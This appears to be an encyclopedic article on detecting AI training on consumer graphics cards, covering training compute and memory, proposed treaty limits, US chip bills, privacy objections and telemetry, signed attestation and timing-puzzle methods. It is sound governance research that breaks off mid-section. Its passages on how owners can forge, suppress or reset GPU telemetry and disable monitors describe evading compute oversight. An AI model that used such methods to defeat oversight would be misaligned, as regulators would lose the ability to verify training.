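# Detecting AI training and fine-tuning on consumer hardware

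## What training does to a computer

Detecting AI training on consumer hardware means using measurements of an ordinary computer to work out whether it is adjusting an AI model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. Consumer hardware covers the computers, phones and graphics cards that individuals buy, as opposed to data-centre chips. The measurements could come from the operating system, the graphics card's driver, the chip itself or a meter on the power cable. Detection has to distinguish training from any other work that keeps a graphics card busy, such as a game, a 3D render, a physics simulation or a finished model answering prompts.

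Interest in detecting AI training comes mostly from AI governance. Several proposals would have governments register, audit or forbid large training runs, and enforcing such rules requires a way to tell when training is happening. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this as a yes-or-no question of whether a GPU (a graphics card, which does many simple calculations at once) is training. The proposals they cite generally don't cover consumer hardware, but Rahman and Tajdari tested three consumer cards to see whether a detector built on some kinds of card works on others.

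Training uses almost no operations that are unique to it. Today's models consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which suit the hardware. When two square matrices double in width, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data only fourfold, so large multiplications keep a chip calculating instead of waiting for memory. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as a large part of why designers favour such models. But inference, which means running a finished model without changing it, multiplies by the same matrices, and plenty of scientific software multiplies matrices too. A detector therefore has to rely on the order and proportions of the multiplications and on what the card keeps in memory between them.

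### One training step

When someone trains a language model on a single graphics card, the program takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and processes it in three stages. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, lists these as the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimization step.

In the forward pass, the card runs the tokens through the model layer by layer to produce predictions. The program compares these with the real text and computes a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong they were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimizer update then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most programs use an optimizer named Adam, which keeps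 two running averages for every parameter and uses them in each update. The program then repeats these steps with the next batch.

Inference runs only forward passes, so it has no optimizer update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and found that the optimizer update made training stand out most. The update does very little arithmetic on a very large amount of data. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it, which would explain why the chip's power dips briefly while it runs. The same should hold on a gaming card, since the update must read and write the same data there, but their measurements come from one H200.

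How often the dip comes depends on how often the program updates the model. A program short of memory can split a batch into small pieces, run the forward and backward passes on each, add up the gradients and update only once at the end. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents training software for gaming cards and benchmarks it with batches of about 500,000 tokens. On one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, the software trained a model with 7 billion parameters at 4,300 tokens a second, or roughly one update every two minutes. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded for five seconds at a time and arranged their runs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Most five-second recordings of the RTX 4090 run would contain none. Someone adapting a model to a small dataset would normally choose much smaller batches, so the updates would come far more often.

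### Counting the work

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs 4, because each layer now needs two matrix multiplications where it needed one before. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, writes them out for a layer that computes y = Wx. One multiplication carries the gradient back through W to the layer before. The other combines the gradient with the input x to find how W itself should change. Each is as expensive as the forward multiplication, so for N parameters and D tokens the total is

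C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to relate the performance of language models to their size and training compute. The estimate is still standard, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it both to a model's first long training on general text and to the shorter training that follows. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP by this estimate. An RTX 4090 would need 42 minutes for that at its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and about an hour at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured.

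Running a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND operations. Training it on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running it on three million, so an operation count alone can't distinguish training from inference.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with one another. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention starts to dominate when texts are about eight times as long as the model is wide (some 33,000 tokens for a width of 4,096). For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N should include only the active ones. The 2:1 ratio between the backward and the forward pass can also vary. Epoch AI, a research group, puts it at 1:1 for a network's first layer when batches are large, and at 3:1 for later layers when batches are small and the network has no compute-heavy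 convolutions.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from inference, since the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt and is then trained towards the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass for generating the answers, another for checking them against a reference copy of the model, and the usual training compute on top. That makes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter per token, of which four are plain inference. Inference probably takes an even larger share of the running time, because generating text token by token makes poor use of a GPU's arithmetic units.

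### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on little data. Full fine-tuning uses the training step described above and can change every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters. This method freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8 (the narrow side of B and A), B and A have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% as many.

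The gradient still has to travel back through the frozen matrices, but the program no longer computes how those matrices should change, which removes nearly a third of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines puts LoRA at slightly more than two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning, or a little over 4ND. The speedup can be smaller in practice. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues saw throughput rise from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per chip, a gain of about a third, compared with the nearly 50% expected from the FLOP count alone. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched the quality of full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold.

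LoRA makes training harder to detect because it reduces the backward pass and the parameter update, the phases that inference lacks. It removes almost half the computation from the backward pass, and the update changes only a small fraction of the parameters and finishes much sooner.

### What sits in graphics memory

*ShardTensor* (2026) sorts the contents of GPU memory into four groups. The parameters and the working space for the current operation are present in both training and inference. Only training adds the other two, which are the optimizer's data (including the gradients) and the activations, intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs.

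The amount of extra data depends on the training setup. A parameter in 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives 12 bytes per parameter as the minimum for ordinary training with Adam: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages. Hugging Face gives 16, because many programs also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) gives 18, with the gradients in 32 bits too. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a setup that needs only 4 bytes per parameter. It uses Muon, an optimizer that stores one value per parameter, and applies each gradient as soon as it is computed, so the gradients don't have to be kept.

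| Contents, without activations or caches | Bytes per parameter | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Training with Muon, gradients not kept (*BitSparse*) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Training with Adam, minimum (*MegaTrain*) | 12 | 84 GB |
| Adam with a 32-bit copy of the parameters (Hugging Face) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Adam with 32-bit copy and 32-bit gradients (*Arctic Long Sequence Training*) | 18 | 126 GB |

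Activations take up additional memory, which grows with the amount of text in a batch. By Hugging Face's formula, a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads needs about 31 GB for the activations from one text of 2,048 tokens. That falls to about 9 GB if the program discards the attention results and recalculates them during the backward pass, as most programs now do. Recalculating everything would save more memory but require an additional forward pass, raising the computation from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. LoRA removes most of the optimizer's data but often leaves the activations as large as before, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). Even so, Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA training fits on a setup only slightly larger than inference needs.

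Inference also needs memory beyond the model's parameters. A language model that is generating text keeps a cache of results for all the tokens so far, and How To Scale Your Model calculates that this cache takes 8 GB for a single text of about 8,000 tokens in a moderately large model. A card that holds far more than the parameters may therefore be running a long conversation rather than training.

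Memory use follows a recognisable pattern within each training step. Activations build up during the forward pass, then are gradually freed during the backward pass while gradients build up, and the update follows. Hugging Face shows this with a profiler, a tool that runs inside the training program. Much of the pattern may not be visible from outside the program. LLMQ, for example, reserves all its memory at startup, so a reading of "memory used" would stay flat even as the use of that reserved memory changed.

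### From application to silicon

A multiplication in a training program passes through several layers before the GPU's silicon executes it. The top layer is the application, which holds the dataset and specifies which model to use and when to update it. The application passes the mathematics to an AI library such as PyTorch, which relies on NVIDIA libraries such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for common neural-network operations. These supply kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. Not every program has all these parts. LLMQ, for example, calls cuBLAS and cuDNN from its own C++ code, without PyTorch. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, controls which programs can use the card. The driver, the manufacturer's software on the computer, turns requests into commands for the particular model of card. Firmware runs on small control processors within the card and manages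 settings such as clock speeds and power limits. The silicon is the bottom layer and executes the instructions.

The purpose of a computation is harder to identify at lower layers of the system. An application that trains a model usually contains an explicit instruction to start the backward pass, but the chip runs this as just another series of kernels. What can be observed at the lower layers is limited to measurements such as power draw, memory use and event counts.

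Control over the computer matters as much as visibility into it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls the programs but not the operating system or hardware, from an operator, who controls the whole software stack. Someone training at home is in the operator's position and can replace the application, the library, the operating system and, with more effort, the driver. Firmware and silicon are much harder to change.

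### Gaming cards and data-centre chips

Nearly all of this works the same way on a gaming card as in a data centre. What differs is mostly the memory and the wiring. Schultheis and Alistarh set the RTX 4090 beside the H100, a data-centre chip of the same generation:

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 165 | 989 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
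| Link to other cards | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Power | 450 W | 700 W |
| Price | $2,000 | $30,000 |

The gaming card offers about two and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar as the data-centre chip, but it has less memory, and newer products have widened that gap. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB and the RTX 5080 has 16 GB, while the B200, a data-centre chip of the same generation, has 192 GB. Recent gaming cards also can't send data directly to one another, so everything they share has to go through the computer's main memory.

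A graphics card's small memory does not rule out serious training. LLMQ trains all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. It keeps about two layers at a time on the card and the rest, about 54 GB, in the computer's main memory, and still reaches 70% of the card's theoretical speed. Four RTX 4090s in one workstation trained a model with 32 billion parameters. This method requires constant traffic between the card and main memory, which training on a chip with more memory would not need.

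The remaining difference is legal. NVIDIA's driver licence of February 2025 lets customers use the software for GeForce cards, its gaming line, only on cards they own, and does not cover "datacenter deployment". An older GeForce licence, still online, also excludes datacenter deployment, except for blockchain processing. Neither licence mentions AI training. The older one states that NVIDIA sells the hardware outright but only licenses the software, so the company's control comes through the software. The 2025 terms also forbid customers to bypass technical limits in that software, so if NVIDIA built a restriction on training into the driver, removing it would breach the licence.

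## Which machines and training runs a rule would cover

Most proposals for governing AI training treat gaming cards and data-centre chips differently, as NVIDIA's licence does. Nearly all of them concentrate on data centres and leave out home computers, either explicitly or by setting limits that a home computer is unlikely to reach. So anyone building a detector for consumer hardware has no agreed rule to enforce and must first decide what it should look for.

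### Three questions for a detector

A detector could show that a graphics card is doing AI work, that the work is training, or that the training has passed a limit.

Detecting AI work of any kind, whether training models or running them (inference), matters mostly for export controls. The think tank IAPS, in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, advises US officials to watch whether buyers in China and other countries of concern use gaming cards for large AI workloads, and inference counts as much as training for this purpose. A treaty on training requires distinguishing the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

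A few seconds of measurements might settle either question. A limit on training compute is harder to check because it applies to a sum. An RTX 4090 at its 16-bit peak would take almost two years to perform 10^22 FLOP and a hundred of them would take a week, but a rule that counts FLOP treats the two runs alike. The total is

C = Σ rᵢtᵢ,

where each i is one session on one machine, rᵢ is the training FLOP per second and tᵢ is the length of the session in seconds. Whoever calculates this has to recognise each session as training, estimate its speed, keep the record through pauses and restarts, and know which sessions worked on the same model. One card can't supply that last piece of information about the others. It would have to come from a central register or from the person doing the training.

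Which runs to add together isn't always obvious, either. A student who trains a thousand unrelated small models may use as much compute as a company that trains one large model, without any single run coming near the limit. But if the thousand models are trials of different settings for the same project, Scher and colleagues might count them together, since their definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over settings.

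Showing that someone stayed under a limit can be much easier. A card can't do more computation than its top speed multiplied by its running time, so a short enough running time rules out a violation whatever the card was doing.

### Limits in proposed agreements

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design. Firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training, including the data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the recorded training would have produced the saved parameters. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

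Shavit's system covers only specialised data-centre chips. Shavit acknowledges that people can still train on unmonitored chips, so the system can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size. Small models can also cause serious harm, and Shavit gives the example of vision models for terrorists' drones. But enforcing rules on small models through hardware would mean policing how individuals use their own computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. Shavit also sees an advantage in leaving small-scale training out of the system's reach, because this gives an authoritarian government less scope to abuse it.

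Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty sets three compute limits. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' theoretical speed, and the last column uses the 6ND rule.

| Limit | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s | Training text for a 7-billion-parameter model |
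|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 240 billion tokens |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days | 2.4 trillion tokens |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 24 trillion tokens |

Ordinary fine-tuning at home is far below these figures. For example, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 24,000 times less compute than the lowest limit. The draft lets people do training of that size without telling anyone.

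The ban at 10^23 FLOP applies to additional training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the treaty. Two runs with the same arithmetic can therefore fall under different limits, depending on where their starting parameters came from. Power draw and memory use would give a detector little indication of the parameters' origin.

Because compute is hard to add up after the fact, the draft also limits hardware. Owners would have to place any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. The same rule would apply to any group with more than 1,280 GB of total memory, which 54 RTX 4090s in one place would exceed. Gaming cards are covered because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes GPUs generally, along with other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Governments would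 also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a single RTX 4090 is well below that.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that much computing power (it cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because smaller groups of chips are hard to find. They expect governments to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. The figure is a compromise, and they say it might have to fall to 8. It works best for the highest training limit, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach. The ban on further training of existing models is easier to evade, since an undeclared group of the same size could exceed its limit in about ten weeks.

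### Current law and the US chip bills

No law in force appears to require anyone to detect AI training on personal computers. Rules that mention training compute generally place obligations on the developer. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

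US export controls apply to some gaming cards, but only when someone ships them abroad. According to IAPS, sending a high-end gaming card to China is subject to licensing, but the card qualifies for an exception because its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

Bills now before Congress use the same distinction. In June 2026, two Republican representatives proposed chip amendments to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would require export licences for chips above certain performance thresholds. The RTX 5090 exceeds one of them, because its memory bandwidth is about 1,790 gigabytes a second and the limit is 1,400. But the amendment excludes any chip "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", so it would not cover the card.

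The second measure, another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), contains the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling. It would require exported chips to have some means of showing that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. It has the same exclusion for chips not meant for data centres, and it exempts every chip inside the United States. An earlier Senate draft also explicitly left out consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the think tank CSIS.

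The Chip Security Act would not detect training even if Congress extended it to gaming cards. The CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, stresses that the bill verifies where chips are, not what they compute. CSIS reports that critics see this as a weakness, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

None of this was law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the final defence package but had not yet released its text. The June amendments are therefore only a guide to the exclusion, and its final wording could differ.

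### Whether to exempt home computers

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the fullest argument for an exemption. They study a security processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders how the owner has used the chip. They want the processor on data-centre chips but think governments could probably exempt gaming cards.

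Their main reason is that large-scale use would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would likely notice a government or major company that trained on gaming cards, and a buyer would become more conspicuous as its share of the world's supply grew. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. Small users could still fine-tune and run models. If this proved dangerous, governments couldn't practically recall the cards people already own, so restrictions on new ones would do little to stop a malicious user.

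The recall problem could get worse over time. Shavit expects old, unmonitored data-centre chips to matter less as newer ones outpace them, which is true for anyone trying to keep up with the frontier. But as training methods improve, an old card becomes more useful each year to someone who only needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

IAPS is less confident that stockpiling would fail. It estimates that a well-resourced Chinese effort could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. In its analysis, which predates GPT-5, those cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and match GPT-5's expected training compute within five years, but not to keep up with the frontier. IAPS also expects data-centre chips' speed advantage over gaming cards in training large models to grow from about three times in 2025 to five times in 2035. It still recommends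 keeping the legal distinction for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't work around. It wants officials to refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

The case for worrying about home computers is that training takes less compute over time. Scher and colleagues make this case most directly, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, they write, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. At that rate, work that needs the computing power of 16 H100s would need only that of one RTX 4090 a little over four years later. A sudden advance could shorten this time. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about an advance that makes much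 better use of fine-tuning, because it might come with little warning.

They propose restricting the research that makes training cheaper, rather than having governments monitor home computers. They are unsure such monitoring is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable", but many people would find restricting research just as objectionable.

Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help those with the most compute. They argue that large developers would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against whatever people train at home, so rules would only need to cover the frontier as it moves. This holds only if defence keeps up with attack. Scher and colleagues expect it to fall behind for at least one technology, possibly biological weapons. If they are right, a model that reaches a certain level of capability can be dangerous however far ahead the leading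 models are.

People at home also don't have to train a capable model from scratch, because they can start from a strong open model and fine-tune it. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier, although it warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Companies trained those models in data centres, so the estimate is little guide to what someone could train at home. Aarne and Petrie assume that malicious users would be unlikely to get hold of powerful models if developers protected them, but models whose parameters have been published don't have that protection.

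*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a position between exemption and full coverage. CNAS would put control mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips but says some limited ones on gaming cards may be useful if those cards become subject to export controls. It would prefer chipmakers to avoid the need by making the two product lines more distinct. Aarne also co-wrote this report, and the positions in the two works are compatible because CNAS is considering how to enforce export rules. That might justify a location check or a licence on a gaming card without any attempt to detect training.

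### The objection to computers that refuse programs

Some people would object to a training detector in home computers even if it worked perfectly. The writer Cory Doctorow gave the best-known version of their argument in a December 2011 talk in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation*. The talk was mainly about copyright and did not discuss AI training.

Doctorow starts from the premise that an ordinary computer can run any program. Lawmakers keep asking for one that runs every program except those they dislike, but nobody knows how to make it. The nearest substitute is an ordinary computer with added software that detects and blocks the forbidden program. Since the owner might want to remove that software, the manufacturer has to hide it or prevent the owner from deleting it, which makes it spyware. Doctorow's example was Sony, which in 2005 sold music CDs that secretly installed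 and hid copy-prevention software on buyers' computers. The argument applies well to AI training, because training uses the same matrix multiplications as many permitted programs.

One reply to Doctorow is that detection is milder than refusal, since a card that only reports training would still run it. But the owner would have the same motive to remove the reporting software, so much of his objection remains. Another reply is that people already accept restricted computers. CNAS points out that iPhones block unauthorised applications and that many online games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating. Aarne and Petrie mention a small tax on general-purpose capability, to encourage makers to sell AI chips locked down like game consoles. Doctorow would call such devices full computers with spyware installed at the factory. Buyers can choose whether to own such a device, but a legal requirement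 covering every graphics card would remove that choice.

CNAS also argues that oversight doesn't require secret monitoring, because owners can use a chip's security features to prove specific claims without revealing private data. This suits a company that wants to demonstrate compliance, but is less helpful with a home user who has no reason to prove anything unless the law requires it.

In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave it a way to read private communications, and abandoned the plan after a fierce public reaction. CSIS compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison because a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. That argument wouldn't apply to a training detector, whose purpose is to find out what the chip is doing.

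## Where to measure, and whether the reading can be trusted

A detector can take measurements from the operating system, the graphics card's driver, counters inside the chip, the card's firmware or a meter on the power supply. The meter's readings are much harder to falsify than those from software on the owner's computer, but the meter records only electricity.

The table compares these measuring points. NVML is NVIDIA's built-in interface for reading a card's telemetry, the measurements a device reports about itself. Performance counters are registers that count low-level events inside a chip, such as instructions executed.

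| Measuring point | What it shows | How often | Cost in speed | Private information exposed | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Running programs, the libraries they load, each program's GPU use | Continuously | Usually small | Names of programs and files, hours of use | Anyone with administrator rights |
| Driver calls | Kernels, memory reserved, data copied | Every call | Rises with the number of calls logged | Structure of the model or program | Anyone with administrator rights |
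| NVML | Power, temperature, clocks, memory, utilization, data traffic | Once a second in tests | None measurable | When and how hard the card works | Anyone with administrator rights |
| Performance counters, read with a profiler | Detailed events within each kernel | Every kernel | Jobs take 13 to 54 times as long | Possibly data from other programs | Anyone with administrator rights |
| Firmware | Counters and settings, read inside the card | Up to the manufacturer | Unknown | Depends on what it reports | The manufacturer, or an owner who defeats its protection |
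| Probe on the card's power cable | Current to the card | 200,000 times a second in one test | None | When and how hard the card works, in fine detail | Someone with physical access |
| Plug-in power meter | Power used by the whole computer | About once a second | None | When someone uses the computer | Someone with physical access |

### The operating system and the driver

Windows and Linux track which programs are running and which shared libraries each program has loaded. Windows also shows how much of the GPU each program uses. A program that loads PyTorch or cuDNN is probably doing AI work, but it may not be training, because inference uses the same libraries. The files it writes are a better clue. A training program normally saves new versions of the model's parameters, which inference doesn't need to do. But monitoring a person's files reveals much more than whether they train models.

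The driver receives every request to the card, including which kernels to run, how much memory to reserve and what data to copy. AI libraries often give their kernels descriptive names, so a log of driver calls would probably identify most ordinary training directly. It would also reveal much of the model's structure, which a company or researcher might want to keep secret.

Rahman and Tajdari use NVML, which shows much less. They read nine signals once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory each are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and data sent to and from the card. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and taking them did not measurably slow the monitored job. From these signals alone, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. For 49 workloads on a desktop RTX 5080, they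 also checked the card's power readings against a household smart plug that measured the whole computer's power use.

The readings are fairly coarse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter on its A100 data-centre chip, so they borrow the 5% tolerance it gives for much older cards. They also cite measurements showing that the power reading changes only about ten times a second, so polling faster would add little. An optimizer update can be much shorter. With LoRA, updating 20 million parameters moves roughly half a gigabyte of data, which an RTX 4090 can do in under a millisecond. NVML can't show such an update directly, so a detector that uses it has to rely on training's average effect on the card.

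Rahman and Tajdari call the nine signals privacy-preserving because they contain no code, parameters or training data, but someone might still be able to infer private information from them. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which one program used power and energy readings to work out the design of a model that another program was running. One reading a second presumably reveals less than the faster measurements such attacks tend to use, but it would still show when a person uses their computer and how heavily.

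### Performance counters

Performance counters come closer to showing what the chip is calculating. WAVE, a monitoring system that Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own, reads 24 counters for every kernel and identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. It relies on Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for debugging kernels, which adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

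Most of that overhead comes from the tool, which NVIDIA built to examine kernels closely rather than run continuously. DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, reports some similar quantities during normal jobs, including how busy the matrix-multiplication units are. A low-overhead monitor based on counters is therefore possible in principle, but the 98.2% result shows that detection may not require one.

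Ordinary programs often can't read the counters. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a support page named after an error message, says that an administrator or a recent driver has closed the counters to regular users for security reasons. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), the public record of the flaw, says the counters could allow a program on the same computer to access data that another application was processing on the GPU. The attack did not work over a network. The restriction wouldn't stop a detector that ran with administrator rights, but the flaw shows that a detector with access to the counters could also be used to spy.

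Apple restricts access further. It documents almost nothing about its Neural Engine, the AI processor in recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reverse-engineers the processor and reports measurements from M1 and M5 chips. The processor has 24 counters that record, for each small unit of work, data such as cycles spent computing, cycles spent waiting for data, bytes moved and energy used. Apple's system software turns the counters off for other developers' programs. When Bryngelson forced them on, the system did not load the program. On the M5, a protected component runs the work and blocks ordinary software from reading the counter values.

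Totals for the whole engine remain readable, including memory traffic, energy and time spent at each clock speed. These are similar to what NVML provides. Bryngelson used them to study performance and did not try to detect training, although the engine can train models.

Bryngelson also found that a program can tell when the Neural Engine is busy without reading any counter. The engine handles one job at a time, so a program can repeatedly submit a tiny job and time the wait. The usual wait was 153 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and about 355 microseconds when another program was using it heavily. Making the other program's job about 64 times larger only raised the wait from 333 to 395 microseconds. The wait can therefore be used to detect that another program is using the engine, but it gives very little information about what that program is doing.

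### Who controls the reading

A person with full control of their home computer also controls the software that reports on it, so they could switch off the monitoring software or make the driver return false numbers. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that a computer with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, including data-centre ones.

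The owner's ability to change a detector's readings matters most when the owner is trying to hide something. A detector inside a standard driver could still catch people who train models without thinking about monitoring. On a school or company laptop, the institution is normally the administrator, so the detector's readings are harder for the user to change. On phones and game consoles, the manufacturer keeps much of the control after the sale.

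Rahman and Tajdari assume the owner wants to hide training, and say a working monitor would need three protections besides the classifier. Ordinary gaming cards have none of these as a finished feature.

| Protection | What it prevents | Gaming computers today |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Software replacing the card's true readings with false ones | Not available |
| Signed telemetry | Someone substituting readings from another job or sending old ones again | Not available |
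| Verified monitoring software | The owner installing an altered monitor that labels everything inference | Partly available on the computer, not on the card |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how signed telemetry could work. Each chip would hold a private key that never leaves a protected part of the hardware, and the manufacturer or regulator would have the matching public key. A meter in the chip would record clock cycles or some other measure of activity, and the chip would sign the result. Anyone with the public key could then check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody had changed it on the way. Rahman and Tajdari add that each report should be tied to a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an old report from an innocent job would fail the check.

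A signature proves where a reading came from, but not that the meter measured correctly. The read path therefore needs its own protection, and the verifier needs attestation, which is a device's cryptographic proof of what software or firmware it is running. Without attestation, a genuine key could sign the output of an altered monitor.

NVIDIA's H100 has some of these parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports that another processor can check. NVIDIA designed these features to protect customers' data in shared data centres. They don't produce a trustworthy record of what the chip has computed, and Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

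Gaming cards offer less support for verifying readings. NVIDIA signs their firmware, which makes it hard to alter, but the signature does not authenticate the readings that the driver passes on. The best available protection is outside the card. The security chip that many online games rely on can prove which operating system and drivers a PC started with. A training monitor could use the same method, as long as the owner kept running the approved system. An owner who started a different system would send no valid report, so someone would have to require reports and follow up on missing ones.

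O'Gara and colleagues think firmware or driver updates could deliver some mechanisms using security features that chips already have. Ansari is less optimistic about meters inside the chip. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and memory accesses, but NVIDIA made them for debugging and did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Kimpson and colleagues write that, as of November 2026, no chip had tamper-resistant read paths or attested monitoring firmware.

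The owner's physical possession of the hardware would remain a problem even with all three protections in place. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves in Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA says the H100's protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections. This is reasonable for a data centre that inspectors visit, but it doesn't help much with a card in someone's home, where nobody would check it.

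### Timing a card's answers

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that doesn't require trust in either the computer or its graphics card. An outside computer sends the card a task, checks the answer and times it. If another job is using the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late.

They tried three kinds of task. The first is a puzzle in which the card tries inputs to a hash function (which scrambles data into a short code) until one gives an acceptable result. The second is a long chain of calculations, each depending on the previous result. The third is a puzzle based on large matrix multiplications, which occupies the units that do most of the computation in AI. On a T4, an older data-centre card, the hash puzzles took longer while a small language model was running, and longer still with a larger one. On an H100, the matrix puzzles showed the same pattern.

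Luck affects how quickly the card solves a hash or matrix puzzle. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n puzzles has a typical relative error of

1/√n.

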